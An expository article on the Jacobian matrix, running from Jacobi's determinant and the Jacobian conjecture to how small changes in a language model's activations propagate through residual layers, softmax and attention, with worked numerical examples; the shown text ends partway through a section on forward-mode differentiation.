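# The Jacobian: From Jacobi's Mathematics to Reading the Activations of Language Models

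## The Jacobian matrix and the parts of a language model

In multivariable calculus, the Jacobian matrix is a table of the rates at which a function's outputs change as its inputs change. A function with one input and one output has a single rate of change at each point, the slope or derivative taught in school calculus. A function with several inputs and outputs has a rate for every pairing of an output with an input, and the Jacobian matrix contains all of them. It is named after the mathematician Carl Gustav Jacob Jacobi (1804–1851), who studied the determinants of such matrices.

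A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, is also a very large function from numbers to numbers. Researchers compute its Jacobians to find out how the numbers partway through the calculation relate to the words that come out at the end. The main example is the Jacobian lens, which the AI company Anthropic published in July 2026. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use it to list the words that a given internal state would, on average, dispose a model to say. The method relies on an approximation taught in a first course in multivariable calculus. A function of two variables is enough to show how the approximation works and where it goes wrong.

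### One slope for each output and input

The function f has inputs x₁ to xₙ and outputs f₁ to fₘ. The *partial derivative* of fᵢ with respect to xⱼ, written ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ, is the change in fᵢ divided by a small change in xⱼ, in the limit as the change in xⱼ shrinks to zero and the other inputs stay fixed. Nachbar's *Multivariate Differentiation* (2018), a set of university lecture notes, explains that one differentiates with respect to xⱼ as in single-variable calculus, treating the other inputs as constants.

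The Jacobian matrix J is the table of all these partial derivatives at one point. It has one row per output and one column per input, so the entry in row i and column j is ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ. A row lists everything that moves one output, and a column lists everything that one input moves. (A few authors lay the table out the other way round, which is worth checking before copying a formula.)

Take the function f(x, y) = (x²y, x + 3y) at the point x = 2, y = 1, where the outputs are 4 and 5. With y constant, the derivative of x²y is 2xy, which is 4 here; with x constant it is x², also 4. The second output has slopes 1 and 3. So the Jacobian matrix at (2, 1) is:

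| | per unit of x | per unit of y |
|---|---|---|
| first output, x²y | 4 | 4 |
| second output, x + 3y | 1 | 3 |

The first row depends on the point. At (1, 1) it would be 2 and 1, and at (0, 1) both entries would be zero. The second row is always 1 and 3 because x + 3y is linear, and a linear function has the same slopes everywhere. More generally, if a function just multiplies its input by a fixed matrix A, its Jacobian matrix is A itself. One step of a language model's calculation has this form, which will make things easier later on.

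When a function has as many outputs as inputs, its Jacobian matrix is square and has a determinant, a single number that gives the local scaling of area or volume. ProofWiki, an online collection of definitions and proofs, warns that people call both the matrix and its determinant "the Jacobian" and recommends the full term wherever the context leaves doubt. Nachbar notes that Rudin's well-known analysis textbook uses the word for the determinant. In work on language models, it nearly always means the matrix.

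### Predicting a small change

What the table is for is prediction. Let d be the list of small changes in the inputs. Then

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + J d

where the product J d gives, for each output, the sum of every input's change times the matching slope. This is the *first-order approximation*. Bright, Edelman and Johnson (2025), in *Matrix Calculus (for Machine Learning and Beyond)*, build their whole treatment on this way of seeing derivatives, and the version of their course on MIT OpenCourseWare puts it in a caption: "The essence of a derivative is linearization". Near the chosen point, a curved function behaves almost like multiplication by a fixed matrix.

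In the example, let x rise by 0.01 and y fall by 0.02, so d = (0.01, −0.02). The predicted change in the first output is 4 × 0.01 + 4 × (−0.02) = −0.04, and in the second it is 1 × 0.01 + 3 × (−0.02) = −0.05. Putting x = 2.01 and y = 0.98 into the function gives actual changes of −0.0407 and −0.05. The first prediction is off by less than two per cent, and the second is exact because that output is linear.

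Here is what happens to the first output as the same change gets larger:

| Change in (x, y) | Predicted change in x²y | Real change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, −0.02) | −0.04 | −0.0407 | −0.0007 |
| (0.1, −0.2) | −0.4 | −0.472 | −0.072 |
| (1, −2) | −4 | −13 | −9 |

A tenfold larger step makes the prediction ten times larger but the error about a hundred times larger. Some algebra explains why. Write a for the change in x and b for the change in y, and multiply out:

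(2 + a)²(1 + b) − 4 = 4a + 4b + a² + 4ab + a²b

The Jacobian gives the terms 4a + 4b, and the approximation drops the rest. Two of the dropped terms, a² and 4ab, are quadratic. Each multiplies two small changes together, so a step ten times larger makes the term a hundred times larger. For the smallest step they add up to 0.0001 − 0.0008 = −0.0007, which is nearly the entire error. The last term, a²b, is cubic and grows a thousandfold with each row of the table. This is why the error grew slightly more than a hundredfold between the first two rows, and why the approximation fails badly in the third.

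Halving the step roughly quarters the error, but the Jacobian alone can't show how small a step has to be. The functions x²y and 4x + 4y − 8 both equal 4 at (2, 1) and both have slopes of 4 and 4 there, but the prediction is exact at any distance only for the second. The functions differ in curvature, which for a single output is described by the *Hessian matrix*, the table of second derivatives. At (2, 1) its entries for x²y are 2, 4, 4 and 0. If x changes by a and y by b, half of the sum 2a² + 4ab + 4ab gives the quadratic terms. For a function with thousands of inputs, the Hessian is far larger than the Jacobian, so the practical check is usually to make the change, run the function again and compare the result with the prediction.

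The approximation also requires the function to be *differentiable* at the point, which means that the error divided by the length of d goes to zero as d does. A function can fail this condition even if all its partial derivatives exist. Nachbar gives the example x³/(x² + y²), with the value 0 at the origin. Its slopes at the origin are 1 along x and 0 along y, so for a step in the direction (1, 1) the Jacobian predicts a rate of change of 1. The actual rate is ½, however short the step, because the slopes along the two axes don't determine the slope along the diagonal. This cannot happen if the partial derivatives exist and vary continuously.

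### The gradient

When a function has one output, its Jacobian matrix has one row. Written as a column, that row is the *gradient*, which may be more familiar. Goel (2025), in *Multivariate Calculus II*, a lecture for a course on the mathematics of machine learning, builds the Jacobian of a function with several outputs by stacking the gradients of the outputs as rows, and gives a neural network layer as the first example of a function that needs a Jacobian.

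The gradient points in the direction in which the output rises fastest. For x²y at (2, 1) it is (4, 4), so a small step of a given length raises the output most when x and y increase equally. The predicted change at right angles to the gradient is zero. For example, if x rises by 0.1 and y falls by 0.1, their predicted contributions cancel. The output actually falls by 0.031, entirely because of the terms that the first-order prediction drops. A first-order effect of zero therefore means that small steps have a small effect, but the output can still depend on movement in that direction. This is easy to forget when the function is a neural network and the table has a few million entries.

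### From text to scores

From here on, the function is a *transformer*, the standard design for large language models. Many of its details don't affect the argument, so this section covers only the parts that a change has to pass through.

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes the list through a stack of *layers*, which share the same design but have their own learned settings. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) gives the usual number of layers as 12 to 96 or more. The list has the same length at every layer, which was 512 numbers in the original 2017 transformer. When the model runs on a text, the list at one layer and one token position is called an *activation*. One can treat it as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers.

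Each layer has two main parts. The *attention* block mixes information from the current position and earlier ones, weighted by how well the positions match. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) block, also called the feedforward layer, transforms the numbers at each position separately.

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the need for attention with a pair of sentences. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "it" means the chicken. If the last word is "wide" instead, "it" means the road. A model that works from left to right processes "it" before it reaches the last word. The activation at "it" might therefore contain information about both the chicken and the road, drawn from earlier positions, even though neither word is likely to come next. Much of the reason for reading activations is that they can hold a good deal of information that the next word doesn't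 reveal.

Neither block replaces the activation it works on. Each takes the current list of numbers as input, computes an update, and adds the update to the list. Researchers call the running total at each position the *residual stream*, and they speak of blocks "reading from" it and "writing to" it. After any number of layers it equals the starting list plus every update so far:

residual stream after layer ℓ = starting list + all attention and MLP updates up to layer ℓ

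*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that this design makes the residual stream the only channel through which the parts of a transformer can affect one another across layers and positions. That makes it the natural place to intervene. If someone alters the residual stream at one position after layer 10, all the effects pass through the layers above, where one can in principle trace them. The alteration doesn't change what later positions took from that position in layers 1 to 10.

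The shared stream also gives researchers a reason to study *directions*, which are patterns of numbers that can be added to or subtracted from an activation. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) argues that because all layers communicate through the stream, it makes sense to analyse a direction across the whole model, even if it came from a single layer's activations. However, Gurnee and colleagues built their lens partly because they think the same direction often means different things at different layers, such as layer 10 and layer 60.

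After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. It first normalises the list of numbers in the stream to keep them in a standard range, then multiplies the list by a fixed table, the *unembedding matrix* W_U, which has one row for every token. Multiplying each number in the list by the matching number in a token's row and adding up the results gives that token's score, or *logit*, which can be any positive or negative number. The *softmax* function turns the logits into positive probabilities that sum to one by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds against any other token by e.

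### A change in an activation

The two-variable example can serve as a small language model. Let (x, y) = (2, 1) be an activation at an intermediate layer, and let f represent all the remaining layers, so that the final residual stream is (4, 5). The model has three tokens, whose rows in the unembedding matrix are (1, 0) for "red", (0, 1) for "blue" and (1, −1) for "green". Leaving out the normalisation, the logits are 4, 5 and −1. Softmax gives "red" a probability of 26.8 per cent, "blue" 73.0 per cent and "green" 0.2 per cent.

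Now change the activation by (0.01, −0.02) as before. The Jacobian predicts that the final residual stream will move by (−0.04, −0.05). Since the unembedding matrix is linear, it turns that prediction into changes in the logits without adding any error of its own: −0.04 for "red", −0.05 for "blue" and +0.01 for "green". Along one direction in the activation, then, there is a definite first-order answer for every word in the vocabulary. (The probabilities need more care. The logit for "red" goes down, but its probability creeps up to 27.0 per cent, because the logit for "blue" goes down further.)

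A real model is larger than this example and has more than one token position. Attention in the higher layers can carry a change at one position to later positions, where it may also shift the logits. The change can't affect earlier positions. As *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) notes in setting out the mathematics of the Jacobian lens, the derivative of any earlier position's final activation is zero, because no position takes input from later ones. An activation at a given layer therefore has one Jacobian matrix for its own position and one for each later position. With activations of 512 numbers, each matrix has 512 × 512 entries, or 262,144 slopes.

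These derivatives hold the text constant, so a Jacobian covers only the influence that runs through the activations. It leaves out the effect of changes to the text as the model writes, when a shift in the logits may change the next word, which then becomes part of the input for everything after it.

Computing 262,144 slopes by changing one number at a time would be slow. The chain rule gives a faster way, by combining the Jacobians of the separate layers. Interpreting the result is harder. The first row of the small table above changed from (4, 4) to (0, 0) between two nearby points. Similarly, a model's Jacobian applies to one set of activations on one piece of text. It can be relied on only for small enough changes, and we can't tell from the Jacobian alone how small they must be. Within those limits, how does a small change in an activation affect the logits of this token and later tokens?

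## Jacobi's determinant and what local derivatives prove

The mathematicians who first worked with tables of partial derivatives mostly wanted one number from them, the determinant. For a two-by-two table, this is the product of the top-left and bottom-right entries minus the product of the other two. The two-variable example at (2, 1), with rows (4, 4) and (1, 3), has determinant 4 × 3 − 4 × 1 = 8. Larger square tables have longer formulas that also add and subtract products of entries.

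### From Cauchy to Jacobi

The determinant named after Jacobi goes back to an 1815 paper by the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy, according to MacTutor's *Carl Gustav Jacob Jacobi*, a biography in the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics archive. Thomas Muir (1904), in *The Theory of Jacobians in the Historical order of its Development*, thought it quite likely that small cases had appeared long before Cauchy, and his notes list a 1769 memoir by Leonhard Euler and a 1773 memoir by Joseph-Louis Lagrange. Both deal with changing the variables in an integral, a problem in which such determinants are hard to avoid.

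Jacobi was born in Potsdam and taught at the University of Königsberg from 1826. He was known mainly for his work on elliptic functions, but Scriba's entry *Jacobi, Carl Gustav Jacob* in the *Dictionary of Scientific Biography* describes most of his research as linking different branches of mathematics. He published about three articles in each volume of Crelle's Journal, the leading German mathematics journal. Early in 1841 he published a systematic theory of determinants there. A separate 41-page Latin memoir, *De determinantibus functionalibus* (1841), or "On functional determinants", followed in volume 22. The memoir deals only with determinants of partial derivatives, including their use in inverting functions and transforming multiple integrals.

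The English mathematician James Joseph Sylvester introduced the name "Jacobian" in 1852, a year after Jacobi's death. He preferred it to Jacobi's own term, "differential determinant", for its "greater brevity", as he wrote in an 1853 sentence quoted in MacTutor's *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (J)*. According to MacTutor's *Earliest Uses of Some Words of Mathematics*, Sylvester also introduced the word "matrix" for the kind of table a determinant is computed from. Jacobi's theorems are about the determinant, but present-day work on neural networks mostly needs the matrix, which keeps every slope separate.

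### Area and dependence

A determinant of 8 means that the function makes small areas about eight times larger. For example, a square with one corner at (2, 1) and sides of 0.01 has an area of 0.0001. The first-order approximation turns its two sides into the columns of the table multiplied by 0.01, which are (0.04, 0.01) and (0.04, 0.03). These are the edges of a parallelogram with an area of 0.0008, eight times that of the square. The true image has slightly curved edges and an area of about 0.000807. For a square with sides of 1, the true factor is about 16, because the determinant, like the approximation it comes from, is accurate only near the point. A negative determinant means that the function also turns small shapes into their mirror images.

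This explains why the determinant appears in integrals, which add up many small pieces. For example, a distance r from the centre and an angle θ give the point (r cos θ, r sin θ), and the determinant of this map is r. Small steps in r and θ therefore sweep out an area of about r times the product of the steps, so the same steps cover more area further from the centre. Adding up these areas over a disc of radius R gives πR². Without the factor r, the total would be 2πR.

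A function can also reduce every area to zero. Let u = x + y and v = (x + y)². The rows of the Jacobian matrix are (1, 1) and (2(x + y), 2(x + y)), so the determinant is 2(x + y) − 2(x + y), which is zero everywhere. This happens because v = u², so the function sends every point of the plane to a single parabola, which has no area.

Jacobi proved that, in general, the determinant is zero at every point exactly when some relation connects the functions. Showing that a relation makes the determinant zero is fairly easy. If v depends on u alone, for example, the row of slopes for v is a multiple of the row for u, so the determinant is zero. The converse is harder, because the proof has to derive a relation from the zero determinant alone. Darling, in *Jacobi, Karl Gustav Jacob (1804–1851)*, credits Cauchy with the easy direction and Jacobi with completing the equivalence. MacTutor lists both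 directions among Jacobi's results and mentions no earlier proof, so Cauchy's share is uncertain.

For the outputs to be dependent, the determinant must be zero at every point. In the two-variable example the determinant is 6xy − x², which is zero whenever x = 0, but neither output is a function of the other. A zero at one point shows only that, to first order, the function flattens small areas there.

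Determinants multiply when one function follows another. If f multiplies small areas by 8 and g multiplies the result by 2, then doing f and then g multiplies them by 16. This follows from the rule that the determinant of a product of two square matrices is the product of their determinants. *Analysis and Translation of Raffaele Rubini's 1857 'Application of the Theory of Determinants'* (Petrilli and Smolenski, 2017) credits Cauchy with the first proof, in a paper of 1812. Doing f and then its inverse changes nothing, so their determinants must multiply to 1. If f has the determinant 8 at a point, a differentiable inverse must have the determinant 1/8 at the matching output. If f has the determinant 0, no differentiable inverse can exist there, since nothing multiplied by 0 gives 1.

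### Running a function backwards

The *inverse function theorem* guarantees that a function has a differentiable inverse on some region around a point if its partial derivatives are continuous and its Jacobian determinant at that point isn't zero. Within the region, different inputs give different outputs, and the Jacobian matrix of the inverse function is the inverse of the original function's Jacobian matrix.

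At (2, 1) the inverse matrix has rows (3/8, −4/8) and (−1/8, 4/8). Suppose we want to raise the first output from 4 to 4.08 and keep the second at 5. Multiplying the inverse matrix by (0.08, 0) gives the input change (0.03, −0.01). At the new input, (2.03, 0.99), the function's outputs are 4.0797 and 5.

The theorem guarantees that such a region exists, but it does not give the region's size. In this example, the outputs (4, 5) also come from one input near (4.37, 0.21) and another near (−1.37, 2.12). No single inverse could cover all three inputs, because it would have to send (4, 5) to three different points.

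One might blame the points in between, where the determinant passes through zero. But a function can repeat its values even if its determinant is never zero. The standard example is

f(x, y) = (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y)

with the determinant e²ˣ, which is positive everywhere. Here eˣ is the output's distance from the origin and y is its angle. Raising y by 2π takes the output once round the origin and back to where it started, so (0, 0) and (0, 2π) both give (1, 0). Along the way the function never folds or flattens anything. Near any point it is perfectly reversible, and the plane still wraps round the origin infinitely many times.

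### The Jacobian conjecture

That example depends on sine and cosine, which repeat forever. Polynomials, which use only addition and multiplication, can't repeat in that way, and mathematicians long wondered whether a polynomial function that is reversible locally must also be reversible as a whole. The *Jacobian conjecture* was about functions with n complex inputs and n complex outputs, where each output is a polynomial in the inputs. According to the conjecture, if the Jacobian determinant of such a function is a nonzero constant, the function has an inverse that also consists of polynomials.

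The map (x, y) ↦ (x + y², y) is a simple example that fits the conjecture. Its determinant is 1 everywhere, and one can undo it by subtracting the square of the second output from the first. Over the complex numbers, requiring the determinant to be a nonzero constant is the same as requiring it never to be zero, because the determinant of a polynomial map is itself a polynomial, and every polynomial that isn't constant is zero somewhere. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes that the conjecture can be viewed as an assertion that local invertibility implies global invertibility.

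It is false in three dimensions. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a counterexample with the company's model Claude Fable 5 and announced it on 20 July 2026. The announcement was a casual post on the social network X, which gave Monash Lens' article *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* its title. With the inputs written as x, y and z, the map and its values at one point are:

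| Output | Formula | Value at (1, −3/2, 13/2) |
|---|---|---|
| first | (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 |
| second | y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy) | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 |
| third | 2x − 3x²y − x³z | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) give the same outputs, even though the determinant is −2 everywhere. In ordinary three-dimensional space, the map doubles the volume of every small region and turns it into its mirror image, yet it sends three separate points to one place.

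Checking the counterexample by hand takes a few minutes, or somewhat longer for the determinant. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it in the proof-checking system Isabelle. Finding it was much harder. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have had terms up to degree 18, and roughly 1,300 coefficients had to be zero. Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao concludes that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

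Tao's post also explains why the map works. Multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q gives a cubic. If the cubic has the roots 1, 2 and 3, any one of them could be the root of L, with the other two belonging to Q. Three pairs are therefore possible, so multiplication isn't reversible overall. But it is reversible near a known pair if L and Q have no root in common, because changing them slightly moves each root only slightly, and one can still tell which root of the new cubic belongs to L.

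Turning this into a counterexample takes two more steps. Doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged, so Tao fixes the scale by setting their *resultant* to 1. The resultant is a quantity that is zero when L and Q share a root. The remaining pairs form a four-dimensional set, but it isn't equivalent to ordinary four-dimensional space, as the conjecture would require. Fixing one suitable coefficient of the cubic cuts the set down to three dimensions, and three free coordinates then describe all the pairs in it, with polynomial formulas in both directions. Tao calls this a miracle and has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. The conjecture is true in one dimension, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line. The two-dimensional case was still open when Tao wrote.

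The title of Cook's (2026) post on the counterexample, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, is right about invertibility but would be wrong about derivatives in general. If we know the whole Jacobian matrix at every point, we can recover the function, apart from a constant, by adding up the small changes along a path, but the determinant discards most of that information.

### Singular values

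The determinant exists only for square matrices, and the Jacobian of the map from an activation to a language model's logits isn't square. The map might turn 512 numbers into tens of thousands of scores, one for each token. When a function has more outputs than inputs, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics replaces the determinant with the square root of det(JᵀJ), where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The map from an activation to the final residual stream has a square Jacobian, so the ordinary determinant exists there.

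The more serious drawback is that the determinant doesn't distinguish between directions. Someone reading an activation wants to know which changes to it would affect the output, and a single scaling factor can't show that. A matrix that stretches one direction a thousandfold and shrinks another to a thousandth has determinant 1, the same as a matrix that changes nothing. In high dimensions, the determinant is also almost useless for measuring how much of a change gets through. If a map shrinks each of 512 directions to 90 per cent of its length, its determinant is 0.9⁵¹², or about 4 × 10⁻²⁴, even though 90 per cent of every change gets through.

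*Singular values* keep the directions separate. Take all the input changes of length 1, which form a circle in two dimensions and a sphere in three. The Jacobian matrix turns the circle into an ellipse, or the sphere into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are half the lengths of its axes. Each comes with an input direction v and an output direction w, both of length 1, such that

J v = σ w

where σ is the singular value. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. This works for a matrix of any shape. (To compute the singular values, one can take the square roots of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ. If there are more inputs than outputs, some of these are zero.)

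For the table with rows (4, 4) and (1, 3), the singular values are about 6.36 and 1.26. A step of length 0.01 along the input direction (0.63, 0.78) moves the outputs by about 0.064, and a step of the same length along (0.78, −0.63) moves them by about 0.013. Multiplying 6.36 by 1.26 gives 8 again, up to rounding, because the product of a square matrix's singular values always equals the absolute value of its determinant.

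For u = x + y and v = (x + y)², one singular value is zero everywhere, and its input direction is the one in which x rises as much as y falls. Jacobi's theorem shows that the outputs depend on each other, and this direction also shows which change to the inputs has no effect on them. Singular values also show when outputs are nearly dependent. If the second function were x + y + 0.001x instead, the outputs would be independent, but the smaller singular value would be about 0.0005, so changing the inputs in the corresponding direction would have almost no effect on the outputs.

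A large singular value doesn't always matter for what a model writes, because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

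## How a small change passes through a network

Determinants multiply when one function follows another because the Jacobian matrices themselves multiply. Suppose f comes first and g second. A small input change d moves the output of f by about J_f d. That movement is a small change in the input of g, which turns it into about J_g J_f d. The *chain rule* says that the product of the two matrices is exactly the Jacobian matrix of the combined function:

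J of (f, then g) = J_g J_f

Here J_f holds the slopes of f at the original input, and J_g holds the slopes of g at f's output. The later function's Jacobian goes on the left, and swapping the two usually gives a wrong answer.

A network with fifty layers is fifty functions in a row, so its Jacobian is a product of fifty matrices. In the simplest kind of network, each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W and then applies one fixed curve to every resulting number. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) writes the Jacobian of such a network as

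(D_L W_L) ⋯ (D₂ W₂)(D₁ W₁)

where each D is a diagonal matrix of the curve's slopes at the numbers that reached it. Training fixes the weights, so the Jacobian varies from one input to another only because the slopes do.

### Layers that add to the residual stream

Because a transformer layer adds its update to the residual stream, it turns h into h + u(h), and the Jacobian of that function is I + A. The *identity matrix* I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and passes every change on unaltered. A is the Jacobian of the update. In a model with L layers, a change to the activation after layer ℓ therefore reaches the final residual stream through the product

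∂h_L/∂h_ℓ = (I + A_L) ⋯ (I + A_{ℓ+2})(I + A_{ℓ+1})

(Strictly, each layer contributes two such factors, because attention and the MLP each add an update.) Multiplying out the product for two layers gives

(I + A₂)(I + A₁) = I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁

Each term corresponds to one route the change can take. The change can skip both updates, pass through either one alone, or pass through the first and then the second. With 32 layers there are 2³² routes, more than four billion.

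Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, uses the same expansion and warns that the other terms may cancel part of the identity, the I at the front of this sum. A change may therefore not survive to the end, even in part. The separate I also depends on the model normalising the input to each block. If the model normalises after the addition instead, the normalisation acts on the old activation too, and no separate identity term remains.

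Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact layer Jacobians for three open models. One was Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. They measured the size of a matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In Llama, the size of A divided by the size of I + A fell from 0.96 in early layers to 0.52 in late ones. Late layers therefore pass on much more of a change unaltered than early layers, which mostly rework it.

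Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the layers' Jacobians together and calculated the *effective rank* of the product, a measure of how many singular values share most of the total. It was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the whole stack. This shows that a few directions dominate, but not that only about seven of the 4,096 input directions survive from end to end, as they conclude. Effective rank weights each direction by the square of its singular value, so if a network amplified seven directions a thousandfold and passed all the others on unchanged, its effective rank would still be about seven. Training is responsible for much of this dominance. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank was about 326 before training and about 42 after it.

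### A network with one neuron

A network small enough to work by hand shows the identity, the update and the limits of the approximation. Its activation is h = (h₁, h₂), and it has one layer left to go. The layer contains a single neuron, which computes

a = max(0, h₁ − 0.4 h₂)

and adds 3a to h₂. When h₁ − 0.4 h₂ is negative the neuron is off and the layer adds nothing. The model has three tokens, with the unembedding rows (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, 1) for "car".

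At h = (1, 2), the neuron computes 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the layer adds 0.6 and the final residual stream is (1, 2.6). The logits are 1 for "cat", 2.6 for "dog" and 1.6 for "car".

The neuron is on, so a rises by 1 for each unit of h₁ and falls by 0.4 for each unit of h₂. Multiplying by 3 gives the second row of A, and the first row is zero because the layer never writes to h₁:

| | per unit of h₁ | per unit of h₂ |
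|---|---|---|
| A, first row | 0 | 0 |
| A, second row | 3 | −1.2 |
| J = I + A, first row | 1 | 0 |
| J = I + A, second row | 3 | −0.2 |

The bottom-right entry is an example of the cancellation Emadi describes. When h₂ rises, the identity passes on the full rise and the neuron subtracts 1.2 times as much, so the net slope is −0.2.

Adding 0.1 to h₁ should move the final residual stream by (0.1, 0.3), and the logits by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. Running the network at (1.1, 2) gives logits of 1.1, 2.9 and 1.8, exactly as predicted, because the network is perfectly linear as long as the neuron stays on. The neuron switches off once h₁ falls below 0.8. Here are some larger changes:

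| Change | Predicted change in cat, dog, car | Real change |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ up by 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 |
| h₁ down by 0.3 | −0.3, −0.9, −0.6 | −0.3, −0.6, −0.3 |
| h₂ up by 1 | 0, −0.2, −0.2 | 0, 0.4, 0.4 |

In the second row, the layer can remove only the 0.6 it was adding, so the logit of "dog" falls by 0.6 instead of the predicted 0.9. The third row is worse because the prediction has the wrong sign. Raising h₂ lowers the logit of "dog" at first, but once h₂ has risen by 0.5, the neuron is off and no longer offsets the effect of h₂, so the logit climbs.

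As with x²y, the Jacobian does not show this. On the other side of the switch, at (0.7, 2), the Jacobian is I, and someone who computed it there would conclude that h₁ has no effect on "dog". The network has no Jacobian exactly at the switch, because the slopes on the two sides differ. Many transformers use smooth curves in place of this sharp corner, so their slopes change gradually.

### What happens to the probabilities

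The last step is the softmax. The logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by. A small change in the logits, dz, moves the second quantity by the average of the changes, weighted by the current probabilities. This gives

dp_i = p_i (dz_i − Σ_j p_j dz_j)

A token's probability therefore rises only if its logit rises by more than the weighted average. At (1, 2) the probabilities are 12.9 per cent for "cat", 63.7 for "dog" and 23.4 for "car". Adding 0.1 to h₁ raises the logits by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and the weighted average of these is 0.251. Only the logit for "dog" rises by more than that, so "cat" and "car" become less likely even though their logits also rise. The formula predicts that the probability of "dog" will rise by 0.637 × 0.049, or about 0.031, and the actual rise is 0.030.

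The formula also shows why a confident model can seem insensitive to changes in its activations. The slope of a token's probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.23 for "dog" here but only 0.0099 at a probability of 99 per cent. A change in the activation could affect the logits equally in both cases but barely change the probabilities in the second, so researchers often trace the derivative only to the logits or the final residual stream, leaving out the softmax.

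Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, checked such predictions on real language models. They made small changes to intermediate activations and measured the change in the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Adding the second-order terms hardly changed the first-order prediction, and the second-order terms alone predicted the loss much less well. So the first-order terms captured most of the effect of these small changes, at least on the loss.

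Another common measurement is the *KL divergence* between the model's original probabilities and its new ones. It is zero when the two sets are equal and positive otherwise, so its slope at the starting point is zero in every direction. A first-order estimate is therefore useless, because the effect of any small change is second-order. Mudarisov and colleagues could still use Jacobians, because the second-order term depends on how far the logits move to first order. They picked directions that should matter and directions that should not, and made changes of equal length along both. At almost every layer, the first group produced KL divergences orders of magnitude larger than the second.

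### How attention carries a change to later positions

The one-neuron network has only one token position. In a transformer, a change can reach other positions only through attention, because the normalisation and the MLP blocks work on each position separately, as *Chaos in reason* (2026) points out.

An attention block gives each visible position a score, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up one *value* per position using those weights. Suppose it is working at position 2 and can see positions 1 and 2. Both have a score of 0, so both weights are ½. The values are 4 and 2, and the output is 3. A change at position 1 can affect this output in two ways:

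- If the value at position 1 rises by 0.1, the output rises by half of that, 0.05.
- If the score of position 1 rises by 0.1, the softmax derivative shifts ½ × ½ × 0.1 = 0.025 of weight from position 2 to position 1. The values differ by 2, so the output again rises by 0.05.

Emadi splits the derivative of attention in the same way, into a value pathway and an attention-weight pathway. In a real model, changing an activation normally affects both the scores and the values. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a variant of its method that holds the attention weights fixed while computing the derivatives. In the example, this variant would keep the effect through the values but miss the effect through the attention weights.

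The attention-weight pathway can stay sensitive even as training makes attention more selective. Emadi measured this early in the training of three models with 774 million parameters. The average largest weight grew from 0.010 to 0.174, but in every layer sampled, at least half of the attention distributions stayed close to the greatest possible sensitivity. A softmax barely responds to its scores when nearly all its weight is on one position, but it is close to its most sensitive when the weights can be split into two groups of about equal total. For example, the uneven weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 can be split into two groups that each total 0.5.

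A layer has a Jacobian for every pair of positions, and each is a block in a grid with a row for each affected position and a column for each starting position. The blocks above the diagonal are zero, as *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) proves for a causal attention map. For a prompt of 128 tokens, 8,256 blocks remain. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, these blocks contain about 139 billion slopes for a single starting layer.

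The chain rule applies to the whole grid of positions and layers. A change at position 1 can reach position 3 two layers later by moving there directly in the first layer, directly in the second, or through position 2. The Jacobian for that pair adds up all three routes. Mudarisov and colleagues use such routes to set an upper limit on how much an activation at one position can affect a prediction at another. They multiply the sizes of the Jacobians along each route, then add up the results. If no route exists, the effect is zero. There are soon too many routes to list. With 20 layers remaining, about 20 million lead to a position ten tokens later.

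### Forward and reverse differentiation

A network's slopes can be accumulated layer by layer. The crudest way to find them is to change one input number slightly, run the network again and compare the outputs. Each run gives one column of the Jacobian, with some error because the change isn't infinitely small. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) recommends this method mainly for testing whether other code is correct. *Automatic differentiation* avoids this error by applying the chain rule to the numbers as the program runs, starting from either the input or the output.

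Suppose the one-neuron network has a second layer that adds half of h₂ to h₁. This layer's Jacobian J₂ has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1). If J₁ is the first layer's Jacobian, the product J₂J₁ has the rows (2.5, −0.1) and (3, −0.2).

*Forward mode* starts from a change in the input. The change (1, 0), one unit of h₁, becomes (1, 3) after the first layer and (2.5, 3) after the second. The vector (2.5, 3) is the first column of the product, and it gives the effect of one input on every output.

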